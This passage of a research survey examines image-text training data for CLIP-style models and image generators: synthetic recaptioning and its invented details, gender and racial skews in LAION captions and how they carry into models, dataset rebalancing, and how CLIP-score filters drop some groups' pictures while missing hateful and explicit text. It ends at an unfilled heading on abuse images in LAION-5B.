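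Synthetic captions were usually longer than the originals and contained more words for visible things. But they were also more alike, and a large sample of them contained fewer different three-word sequences than the same number of original captions. This may explain why their advantage on ImageNet shrank as the data grew, from 2.5 points with 400 million pairs to 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. Adding images brings in fewer new words when one model writes all the captions than when people write them.

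Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, generated new captions for all of the roughly 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B. Their captioner combined LLaVA-1.5 with the language model LLaMA-3, and its captions averaged about 49 words, compared with 10 for the originals. They trained CLIP models on different mixtures of original and new captions. The last column of the table shows how often the model's first choice of COCO picture for a caption was correct.

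| Share of original captions | ImageNet | Finding the COCO picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% |

Replacing all the original captions nearly halved ImageNet accuracy, while keeping a tenth of them recovered most of the loss. A likely reason is that ImageNet tests whether a model can name things, and web captions often contain little besides names. For example, one photo's original caption was "Western Kingbird", while the new one describes a small grey and yellow bird with a black beak and never names the species. Length may matter too, because a model trained only on long paragraphs isn't trained on text as short as a category name.

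Whether synthetic captions are better than users' own depends on the test. On COCO, every mixture with at least 10 percent original captions did better than the originals alone. COCO's captions are plain descriptions by paid workers, so they resemble what a captioning model produces. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they compared two versions of BLIP2. Captions from the version with extra training on COCO raised retrieval on Flickr photos from 50.7 to 54.9 percent but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.1 to 22.7 percent.

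Mishra and colleagues at Meta found that, for videos from Facebook and Instagram, synthetic captions were significantly better than users' captions for retrieval but made the model worse at classifying videos. They suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3 percent of the captions, and had a small language model rewrite them.

### What they do for image generators

Image generators benefit more clearly, because users want a picture that follows the whole prompt. Betker and colleagues trained otherwise identical generators on different captions and measured how well their pictures matched the prompts. The synthetic captions helped slightly when the prompts were people's original captions and much more when the prompts were long descriptions. The finished DALL-E 3 correctly followed 70.4 percent of the prompts in a standard difficult set, compared with 49 percent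 for DALL-E 2, but it also had many other improvements.

A generator trained on long captions needs long prompts. Li and colleagues compared a generator trained only on their new captions with one trained on the originals, using a standard measure of realism on which lower scores are better. The generator trained on the new captions scored worse when the prompts were short COCO captions (37.6 against 32.5) but better when they were detailed (27.8 against 36.2).

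*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect more closely. On a test with short prompts, a model trained on short synthetic captions scored 0.47 out of 1, and one trained on long captions scored 0.17. When a language model first expanded the prompts into paragraphs, the short-caption model scored 0.60 and the long-caption model 0.73. Long training captions were therefore better even for people who type short prompts, as long as a language model expanded the prompts first. OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to expand prompts for DALL-E 3.

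Machine-written captions can replace the users' own text entirely. Zeng and colleagues trained the i1 image generator on public collections, including about 98 million images from YFCC100M, but used only captions written by a captioning model. The generator therefore learned nothing directly from the titles and tags that Flickr users had given their photos. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million images, also uses synthetic captions in place of alt text, which it describes as often missing or only loosely related to the picture. Its captions range from lists of keywords to long descriptions, and 90 percent are short or medium-length.

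Some original text may still be worth keeping. *MIRO* (2025) describes an image generator trained with quality scores for its images as well as captions. Without any synthetic captions, it followed prompts about as well as ordinary models trained only on synthetic ones. It also required less computing, because scoring an image takes much less than describing it with a large model. The best version used half original and half synthetic captions.

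### Invented details and stock phrases

A captioner can describe things that aren't in the image, which is known as hallucination. For image generators, this may be worse than leaving something out. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) compared training captions and found that accuracy had more effect than completeness on how well a generator followed its prompts.

Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, measured invented details in the captions of several large collections. They took the first 64 words of each caption and had a model split them into single claims, such as "the car is red". That model and a second one from a different family then checked each claim against the picture. The researchers also counted how many captions began with one of the collection's 100 most common five-word openings. In the table, the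 ranges for unsupported claims cover both models' results, and the last row covers the researchers' own captions for five collections.

| Captions | Claims the picture doesn't support | Captions with a common opening |
|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp, by Li and colleagues | 18–22% | 28% |
| PixelProse | 13–16% | 65% |
| PD12M | 10–13% | 91% |
| CC12M-LLaVA-NeXT | 7–10% | 23% |
| New captions by Oh and colleagues | 3–9% | 4–16% |

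Recap-DataComp's captions contain about ten claims each in this test, so around two of them are wrong. The newer captions contain more claims, and a larger share of them are correct. Oh and colleagues were assessing their own work, and one of the two checking models came from the same family as their captioner. The other model, however, ranked the collections in the same order. They also asked people to check 137 claims from one group of images. The people rejected outright none of the claims in the newer captions, 4 percent of those in CC12M-LLaVA-NeXT and 15 percent of those in PixelProse, but they were unsure about many others.

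Stock phrases in machine-written captions come largely from the captioner's instructions. PixelProse's captioner was instructed to start with words like "This image displays", and every caption in the sample opened with such a phrase. Oh and colleagues gave one captioner two different instructions for the same images. With a general request for a detailed caption, 60 percent of the captions began with a common opening. With an instruction to write as a user would write a prompt, starting with the main subject, only 14 percent did. The second set also contained more correct claims in the first 64 words, about 14 instead of 11, though its error rate was slightly higher.

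*Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) tries to make captions more varied by assigning the captioner different expert roles, so that one caption focuses on a picture's composition and another on its details or context.

### Names and places

A captioner usually can't tell from the picture alone where it was taken or who is in it. One image in DataComp-1B came with the text "Moyie BC railway". The new caption by Li and colleagues describes a yellow train beside a body of water, with trees in autumn colours, but doesn't name the place. The new caption for a café called Van Gogh includes the name only because the captioner could read the sign.

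Betker and colleagues found that their captioner often made up the genus and species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed in the picture. It also made up bird species or left them out. As a result, DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing particular species.

Developers can reduce the loss by showing the captioner the original text. *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) did this for a billion images, giving the captioner each image's alt text and the title of its web page. The instructions were to use any brand name in that text and to leave out anything the captioner couldn't see with certainty.

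*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a captioner trained to combine an image's alt text with the visual content, for example by naming the chemical in a picture as oxalic acid. The method raised the share of captions with no invented details from 48.3 to 77.9 percent.

The original text can be wrong too. If someone titled a whole holiday album "Day at the beach", a captioner given that title might describe a photo of the airport as a beach. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), another image generator, therefore measures how well the web text matches the picture before deciding how to use it. When the match is moderate, the captioner sees both the picture and the text, and writes an expanded caption that keeps the names. *Nucleus-Image* also records which captions drew on web text.

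### Omissions that captioners inherit

Captioning models learn largely from text people have written, so their captions repeat some of the same omissions. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, with instructions to include the number and relative position of objects. Kamath and colleagues found that it used more number words and spatial terms than the workers who captioned COCO, but many were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. After they removed these errors, 6.0 percent of GPT-4's texts had correct counts, compared with 10.4 percent of COCO's captions.

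Such errors carry over to models trained on the captions. Betker and colleagues report that DALL-E 3 was unreliable with phrases like "to the left of" and "behind", and blame their captioner, which described objects' positions unreliably. Newer captioners are better but still make mistakes. The one chosen for *GPIC* scored 1.60 out of 2 for spatial understanding, the best of the models tested.

The audit by Oh and colleagues can't detect omissions, because it checks only the claims that a caption makes. It is also less dependable for counts, one of the two kinds of claim on which the checking models disagreed most. A developer can ask a captioning model for counts and for things that are absent, as Kamath and colleagues asked people to provide. But a model that can't count the chairs in an image will put the wrong number in the caption, and any model trained on that caption will learn from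 the error.

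## What captions say about people, and the stereotypes models learn

A model can learn from captions that a word goes with one group more than another, even if no single caption is prejudiced. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures with "nurse" in the caption and 900 of them show women, while women appear in only half of all its pictures. When CLIP is trained to match a "nurse" caption with its picture, a hospital ward or a uniform is the best clue, but if both are missing, a picture of a woman is a better guess than a picture of a man. Training therefore teaches CLIP to associate "nurse" with the features that distinguish women in photos. An image generator trained on the same pictures and captions learns to draw women when a prompt mentions a nurse.

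The skew can come from who is in the pictures, from whose gender or race the captions mention, or from the words captions use to describe different people. In the nurse example, it comes entirely from the pictures, so more careful captions would not remove it.

### Whose gender or race people mention

People tend to mention what they find unusual. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains the linguistic idea of markedness, in which people treat a dominant group as the unlabeled default and name other groups explicitly. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found this pattern in English, Dutch and German descriptions, whose writers often called non-white people "black" or "Asian". The Dutch and German writers called someone white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture.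 These writers were hired to describe the images, but uploaders have even less reason to state what their friends take for granted.

CLIP has a similar default. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well CLIP matched white people's faces to "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a white person". The neutral caption matched better for 51 and 54 percent of the faces in two image sets and for 33 percent in a third. In two of the three sets, the neutral caption matched better significantly less often for other groups.

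Mentioning gender only for women also changes what a word means when it stands alone. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures of pilots show women. Twenty of those 30 have captions that say "female pilot", and no caption says "male pilot". Of the 80 pictures captioned only "pilot", 10 show women. A generator that reproduced these pairs perfectly would draw a woman for one "pilot" prompt in eight, and would seem to exaggerate the skew in its data, where 30 percent of the pictures show women.

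*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of occupations had a considerably stronger gender skew than the matching pictures in LAION. But the training captions often stated a person's gender and the prompts did not. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for such differences, this apparent exaggeration shrank drastically. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) also compared the model with LAION and found that the direction of the difference varied by occupation. The generated pictures were more skewed than the data for "firefighter", about equally skewed for "coach" and less skewed for "designer".

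### Different words for different people

Even when captions mention the same facts, their tone can differ. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) recorded the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO's pictures. Captions for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people differed in sentiment and word choice, and newer captioning systems produced larger differences than older ones. COCO's workers had strict instructions, so rules about content don't remove this problem.

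Replacing users' captions with machine-written ones may not remove racial bias. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared what models wrote about closely matched pictures of Black and white people. The texts often called Black people "Black" or "African-American" but didn't call white people "white", and words like "urban" and "ethnic" appeared more often in texts about Black people. The model LLaVA made up a childhood in a poor neighbourhood for a Black male runner and parents who were successful in business for a white female runner. Because the runners differ in gender as well as race, this example illustrates the pattern but doesn't isolate the effect of race.

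### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Until recently, nobody had counted who appears in a whole web collection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) covers the 376 million LAION-400M pairs whose images could still be downloaded. A detection program drew about 277 million boxes, one around each person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable at that size, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. When a person checked 200 images, 82.5 percent had no errors, 10 percent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 percent lacked a box for someone.

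To label gender, Girrbach and colleagues had three vision-language models sort three million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They chose 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, or two of the three for some "mixed" boxes. They used most of these to train a classifier, which then labelled everything. For race or ethnicity, they began with images whose alt text contained a related word, such as a country's name, and kept those that all three models put in the matching category. They used these images to train a second classifier with seven categories plus "unclear".

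Two people then labelled 648 of the images by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On race, the two people's kappa was only 0.654, and the classifier's average kappa with them was 0.638. The classifier agreed with the two people almost as well as they agreed with each other, but the categories themselves are unstable. People disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. On gender, the classifier and the people never confused "male" with "female", though the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing when the person was mostly hidden.

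The labels record how someone looks to others, not how that person identifies, and they leave out non-binary people. The race classifier was trained on pictures for which the alt text and three models agreed, so it learned from people who look typical of a category.

About 42 percent of the boxes show men and 35 percent show women. About 28 percent show people perceived as White, four times as many as show people perceived as Black, the next largest group. More than half have no clear race label. These percentages reflect the collection's focus on English text as well as who gets photographed.

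### Crime words and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues next searched the alt text for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". For each group, they calculated

Δ = (share of pictures with crime words / share of all pictures) − 1

after leaving out pictures with mixed or unclear labels. A value of 0 means that the group appears with crime words exactly as often as expected.

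| Perceived group | Change from expected share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern make up about three times their expected share of the pictures with crime words. If they made up 2 percent of all the pictures, they would make up about 6 percent of those with crime words.

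Alt text can contain a crime word without accusing the person in the picture. The list includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery", so a photo of a prosecutor counts, and an advertisement for phone batteries might too. The 206 percent figure also depends on a category that people found hard to agree on. If the race classifier relies on clothing or surroundings, as the gender classifier sometimes does, it may label people in pictures of war and policing as Middle Eastern too often. But CLIP's training doesn't distinguish an accusation from a mention, so even innocent captions can strengthen the model's association between the word and the group.

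Sentiment followed a similar pattern. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33 percent of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21 percent for women. The share was highest for pictures of people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 40 percent. But hateful text was more common with pictures of women.

### From the data to the model

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether these patterns predict what models learn. They focused on gender and used more than 2,600 words for social roles and traits, each appearing at least 100 times in the alt text. Most of the words came from a *Nature* study of about 3,500 social categories, which found stronger gender bias in online images than in online text, according to Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*.

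For each word c, the researchers took the pictures that show only women or only men and calculated the percentage that show women. This is the skew in the data. For CLIP, they calculated an association score:

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over F and M together

Here F is a set of pictures of women, M is a set of pictures of men, and cos is the similarity CLIP calculates between a picture and the word. Suppose the average similarity with "nurse" is 0.24 for women and 0.21 for men, and the standard deviation is 0.03. The score is then 1, which means the pictures of women are on average one standard deviation closer to "nurse" than the pictures of men. A negative score means the word is closer to the pictures of men.

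With test pictures from LAION-400M, the correlation between the skew in the data and CLIP's scores was 0.84, which means that a straight line accounts for 71 percent of the variation between words (R²). With two other sets of test pictures, R² was 57 and 64 percent. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used prompts such as "A picture of a nurse", collected up to 100 pictures per word that clearly showed one man or one woman, and counted the women. R² was 64 percent for one version of the model and 63 percent for another.

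How often a word appears with women in the data predicts about 60 to 70 percent of the variation in the models' gender bias across words. This doesn't mean that the data cause that share of the bias. R² also doesn't measure how strong the bias is, because a model that doubled every skew in its data would still have an R² of 1.

A causal link is plausible, since these CLIP models learned what the words mean from LAION-400M. But Girrbach and colleagues didn't retrain a model on altered data, so they can't separate the effect of direct co-occurrence from the effects of other patterns that accompany it. For example, "nurse" may also become associated with women because it appears near words like "maternity". The link is even less direct for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M, and interprets prompts with a CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on other data.

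Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points. But some of the remaining differences skew toward men. Words that appear equally often with men and women in the data tend to lean toward men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion draws mostly men for many words that appear mainly with women. Captions that say "female pilot" but never "male pilot" would have this effect, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

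The same test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appear often enough with pictures of non-white people. It therefore doesn't show how much of the racial skew in the data's crime words reaches the models. Other evidence suggests that some of it may. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, in which some large CLIP models became 65 percent more likely to label Black men "criminal" when trained on two billion LAION pairs instead of 400 million. Some smaller models became less likely to do so.

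### Hashtags and users' own captions

All of this concerns alt text, which often comes from shops and news sites. The most direct evidence about text that people write on social platforms comes from SWAG, Meta's hashtag model. Singh and colleagues had it predict five hashtags for each of 178,448 Instagram photos labelled by skin tone, and for each photo in UTK Faces, a public collection labelled by apparent age, gender and race. The model predicted #football and #basketball more often for men, #makeup and #bikini more often for women, and #rip, probably meaning "rest in peace", more often for older people.

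The most troubling result was that the model predicted #mugshot and #prison more often for Black people. Singh and colleagues found that the test collection, UTK Faces, contains real mug shots, which disproportionately show Black people. They then counted #mugshot predictions on the Instagram photos and found seven for people with the lightest skin tone (0.0078 percent) and one for people with the darkest (0.0023 percent). They concluded that the result was more likely due to the test collection than to the model, and that hashtag models may carry smaller risks than language models.

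Eight predictions are too few to show that the association is absent. Singh and colleagues themselves called the experiments "not fully conclusive".

In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, also at Meta, tested a model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and their hashtags. They adapted it and several others to ImageNet's labels and counted how often each labelled people as animals or as "prison". On one set of faces, models trained on images alone made the fewest such errors, while the hashtag model and one trained on ImageNet's labels made more and had larger gaps between groups. On a set of everyday photos, models trained on Instagram images tended to do worst, whether or not their training included hashtags, which suggests that the choice of images mattered more there than the text.

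In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, including the 15 million YFCC100M photos captioned with Flickr users' titles and descriptions. Their score has the same form as d(c), but measures whether one group is closer than another to pleasant words and pictures. The choice of dataset predicted the scores better than anything else they examined. Models trained on LAION had significantly higher scores than those trained on CC12M, a web collection whose makers replaced people's names with a general word for a person. Models trained on the Flickr captions did not clearly differ from the CC12M models.

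This might mean that Flickr captions teach weaker stereotypes, or simply that models trained on 12 or 15 million pairs have weaker associations of every kind. The tests also include flowers and insects, where a strong association mostly shows that a model has learned well. Ghate and colleagues allowed for dataset size in their calculation, but size is hard to separate from source when each source has its own typical size.

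The comparison with CC12M suggests that the text matters. Girrbach and colleagues found that CC12M's images show roughly the same mix of people as LAION-400M's, so the pictures alone probably don't explain the lower scores.

There is no comparable test for Reddit, but *RedCaps* (2021), a collection of Reddit users' pictures and captions, notes that the site's users don't represent all groups equally. It advises particular caution with models that make predictions about people.

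### Rebalancing the data

Changing the data and training again is a better test of cause than a correlation. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did this with more than 150 models, most of them trained on one billion pairs from WebLI. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a difference between a group's share of the data and a chosen target, such as half men and half women. Association bias is a difference in how often something occurs with each group:

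association bias = |P(occupation | woman) − P(occupation | man)|

If 3 percent of the women and 0.5 percent of the men in a collection appear as nurses, the association bias for "nurse" is 2.5 percentage points. The researchers' software gives each image-text pair a probability of staying in the collection, chosen so that the two genders become equally common and gender no longer correlates with occupation. This removed about 10 percent of the pairs.

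In some versions, they also removed correlations between gender and related things such as computers and briefcases. Otherwise, a model might still connect pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. Removing these extra correlations reduced the models' tendency to prefer "man" over "woman" for unrelated pictures, but made the association between gender and occupations harder to remove, probably because the software couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

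Using balanced data for only the last 10 percent of training corrected most of the general preference for one gender. The association between gender and occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came early or late. A short round of extra training therefore does little to correct stereotypes about jobs.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also trained two SigLIP models, relatives of CLIP, on 10 billion examples each. They gave each model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had it choose which one had a given occupation. The table shows each model's largest gap, across all occupations, between how often it chose one gender and how often it chose the other.

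| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose the favoured gender about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for the model trained on balanced data. Co-occurrence in the data seems to cause part of the bias, but removing it closed only between 12 and 28 percent of the gap. Errors in the automatic gender and occupation labels and indirect associations may account for some of the rest. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues call balancing "insufficient" by itself.

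With better-filtered data and the SigLIP design, balancing raised ImageNet classification accuracy from 77.0 to 77.5 percent and also improved retrieval. With lightly filtered data, it improved classification but hurt retrieval, because it removed many pictures of people.

Filtering for quality doesn't necessarily reduce bias. In Ghate and colleagues' comparison, the datasets with the highest bias scores were those of the DFN family, whose makers used a neural network to select good image-text pairs. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on whether they could recognise blond hair regardless of gender, and scored each on the group it handled worst, typically blond men. Models trained on one of the DFN datasets, DFN-5B, did best, averaging 86.2 percent. Evidently a model can be good at ignoring gender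 when it names a hair colour and still connect some groups with unpleasant things. Making the model bigger didn't help with hair colour. In 16 of 26 comparisons where only the model's size differed, the larger one did worse on its weakest group.

Developers can also adjust a model after training. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) describes a debiasing method with adjustable strength. At a moderate setting on CLIP's text side, it reduced a measure of social skew from 16.7 to 7.1, while accuracy on a simple classification test fell only from 99.1 to 98.5 percent. At full strength on the image side, it reduced the skew from 18.8 to 10.6, but accuracy fell from 99.5 to 59.1 percent.

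## Automated filters and the harmful material they miss

Web collections are too large for people to check, so developers use software to decide which image-text pairs to keep. These filters discard most of what a crawler collects, and models trained on the rest are usually better at naming what a picture shows. But the most common filter removes pictures of some groups of people more often than others. Filters have also let through hateful text, pornography and, in LAION-5B, links to images of child sexual abuse.

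### The usual filters

Simple text rules often come first because they take very little compute. Gadre and colleagues, who built the DataComp benchmark for comparing filters, tested a typical set. It keeps a pair only if the caption is in English and has more than two words and more than five characters. The picture's shorter side must be over 200 pixels, and its longer side less than three times as long. These rules remove camera file names such as "IMG 0412". They would also remove the invented photo of the dog on the sofa, because its caption, "lazy Sunday", has only two words.

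Other software removes duplicates. For CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues deleted repeated combinations of web address and text, so a picture posted at two addresses could stay in twice. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) cites an estimate that nearly 30 percent of the pairs in LAION-2B, about 700 million, are duplicates. An image generator can memorise a picture that appears many times in its training data and reproduce it almost exactly.

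Classifiers then screen for nudity and abusive language. Gadre and colleagues used one program to find obscene, sexual or threatening text and another to find explicit images. Together they removed about 19 percent of the 16.8 billion pairs the team had downloaded.

### The similarity score

The filter that removes the most is usually the similarity score, which measures how well CLIP thinks a caption fits its picture. For a picture's list of numbers x and a caption's list y, it is the same cosine that CLIP uses in training:

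cos(x, y) = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σᵢ xᵢ² · √Σᵢ yᵢ²)

The real lists have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a photo of a dog on a sofa has the list (3, 4, 0) and its caption, "Rex on his sofa", has the list (0, 2, 5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 8. The lengths of the lists are 5 and about 5.39, which multiply to about 26.9, so the score is 8 / 26.9, or about 0.297. The pair would pass LAION-5B's threshold for English text, which was 0.28, but fail LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3.

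The same score can mean different things with different CLIP models. To keep the best-matching 30 percent of CommonPool, a developer needs a threshold of 0.281 with one of OpenAI's models and 0.243 with a larger one. Developers choose the threshold by training models on the data kept at different thresholds and seeing which model does best on standard tests.

### What filtering gained

Gadre and colleagues trained models of the same design on differently filtered versions of CommonPool. They trained each model on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so they used the smaller versions several times over.

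| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| LAION's (English, score above 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Top 30% by score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 58.8 | 65.0 |
| Top 30% by score, and similar to ImageNet's images | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 60.8 | 66.3 |

The last filter, which produced DataComp-1B, sorts the images into 100,000 groups and keeps the groups closest to ImageNet's training pictures. Part of its gain on ImageNet therefore comes from choosing data that resemble the test. LAION's filter was better for retrieval. Choosing pairs at random never helped, so the gains came from which pairs the filters kept, not from having fewer pairs.

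Simple rules account for a good part of the improvement. In a pool a tenth of the size, filtering by language, caption length and image size raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9 to 51.6 percent, while filtering by similarity score raised it to 57.8 percent.

Later filters did better. *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) used a model trained specifically to select data, and a CLIP model trained on the selected pairs reached 81.4 percent on ImageNet. Its average over the 38 tests was 66.9, only 0.6 points higher than that of DataComp's best model, which had the same design. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) reports that training on 150 million pairs with model-rewritten captions gave slightly better retrieval than training on two billion pairs filtered in this way. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), Kang, Li and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code design and test filters on DataComp's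 smallest pool, and it clearly beat the top-30-percent rule. But it is hard to improve on the plain score with a simple formula. A filter in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025), which favours informative captions, did not surpass it.

Strict filtering can also lower accuracy when training is long. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, trained small models on about 11.5 million pairs from CommonPool for eight times as long as DataComp's rules prescribe. ImageNet accuracy was 9.0 percent with all the pairs but 7.3 percent with only the 30 percent that OpenAI's CLIP scored highest, probably because training repeated each of those pairs about 30 times. Training on all the pairs but using the high-scoring ones twice as often gave 9.8 percent.

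Nicolicioiu and colleagues then repeated the experiment without OpenAI's model. They trained a model on all the data, used it to score the pairs, doubled the weight of the 30 percent with the highest scores, and repeated the process. A new model trained on the final mixture scored 9.9 percent, so at this scale a model's own scores can be used to select training data about as well as those of a much stronger model.

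### Why the score makes mistakes

A low score may mean that the caption is wrong, or that CLIP can't recognize what the caption describes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues give the examples of Covid-19 and the word game Wordle, which OpenAI's CLIP handles badly because they became known after it was trained. A filter that uses this model will tend to discard the pictures that could teach a new model about such subjects.

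The same applies to places and languages that were rare in CLIP's training data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that filtering with CLIP can reduce a collection's cultural diversity, even though it usually improves benchmark scores. OpenAI's documentation lists deployed uses of CLIP as out of scope.

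A high CLIP similarity score doesn't show that a caption is harmless. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) constructed examples in which a misogynist or racist description of a picture would pass LAION-400M's filter and a reasonable one would fail. If CLIP has learned to associate a group with an insult, using that insult in the caption of a picture of the group raises the score.

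### Whose pictures the filter removes

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues measured how filtering affected different groups. They applied DataComp's top-30-percent rule to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and compared the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

The researchers first searched the captions for words that name a group, leaving out "black" and "white" because they mostly described clothes. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions naming other groups. Those with "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time, about twice the overall rate.

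In the face analysis, by contrast, filtering reduced the share of women. Amazon's face-analysis software found about 11,000 pictures with exactly one face in a sample of 100,000. Faces labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Among faces labelled under 20, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, but at older ages the pattern reversed. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already less common.

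By race, however, the filter did not favour the largest group. White faces made up 67 percent of the sample before filtering, but faces grouped as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. The researchers estimated race by comparing each face's CLIP representation with those of people who had stated their own race.

The differences by language were larger. English captions passed 48 percent of the time, which implies that their share of all captions rose from 35.5 percent before filtering to about 57 percent afterwards. Websites with non-Western country domains generally had lower pass rates, and some of this difference remained when only English captions were compared.

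The filter's pass rate also varies by type of website. It was by far the highest for stock-photo sites. Pinterest and WordPress, where users post their own material, are common in such collections but don't have high pass rates. This may be because commercial sites describe their pictures more literally than people who post for friends.

Hong and colleagues warn that their labels are guesses by software and that the differences between groups may not come from how CLIP treats them. Some groups' pictures may appear more often on sites with careful alt text, for example. Either way, the filter removes more of the other groups' pictures, but a fairer scoring model would not fix the problem if the cause is bad alt text.

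### Hateful and sexual text

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had found pornography, racial slurs and stereotypes in LAION-400M in 2021. Two years later, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether a larger collection was any cleaner. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, and had a language classifier give each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. Their measure is the hate content rate:

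HCR(P) = 100 × (captions with a score above P) / (all captions checked)

When P was set at 0.5 and a caption was flagged if any of its three scores was higher, the rate was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B. The paper reports an increase of about 12 percent, a cautious figure that compares the top of LAION-400M's margin of error (0.304) with the bottom of LAION-2B's (0.341). Comparing the two rates directly gives an increase of 15 percent, or one more flagged caption in every 2,200. At the estimated rate of 0.344 percent, LAION-2B contains about eight million flagged captions.

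The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it doesn't show that size was the cause. LAION had also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.28, so pairs like the one in the worked example could enter only the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible explanation, yet conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. Testing that conclusion would require collections of different sizes with the same threshold.

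The rates also depend on a single classifier, which Birhane and colleagues had not tested on different varieties of English. One of their examples, which scored 0.90 for hate, is a partisan headline about immigrants and taxes that some readers would call hateful and others merely political. Birhane and colleagues also cite earlier research in which such classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often. A developer who deletes everything above a threshold may therefore delete harmless text by the people whom hate speech targets.

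LAION's safety classifier checked only the images. About 6 percent of the LAION-2B images it flagged as unsafe had captions that were probably hateful. After researchers removed the flagged images, 0.24 percent of the remaining captions were still probably hateful. Most hateful captions therefore accompany images that look harmless, so an image filter can't find them.

CommonPool's filters checked both text and images, but they also missed harmful material. Hong and colleagues looked up the websites behind about 400,000 of the dataset's image-text pairs and found that 1 percent came from sites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. They read the captions from those sites and found 211 that were sexually explicit, 11 of which also passed the similarity filter. Scaled to the full collection, these counts suggest roughly seven million explicit captions before the similarity filter and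 350,000 after it, although the second estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 11 captions. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers read only English captions from sites already classed as unsafe.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

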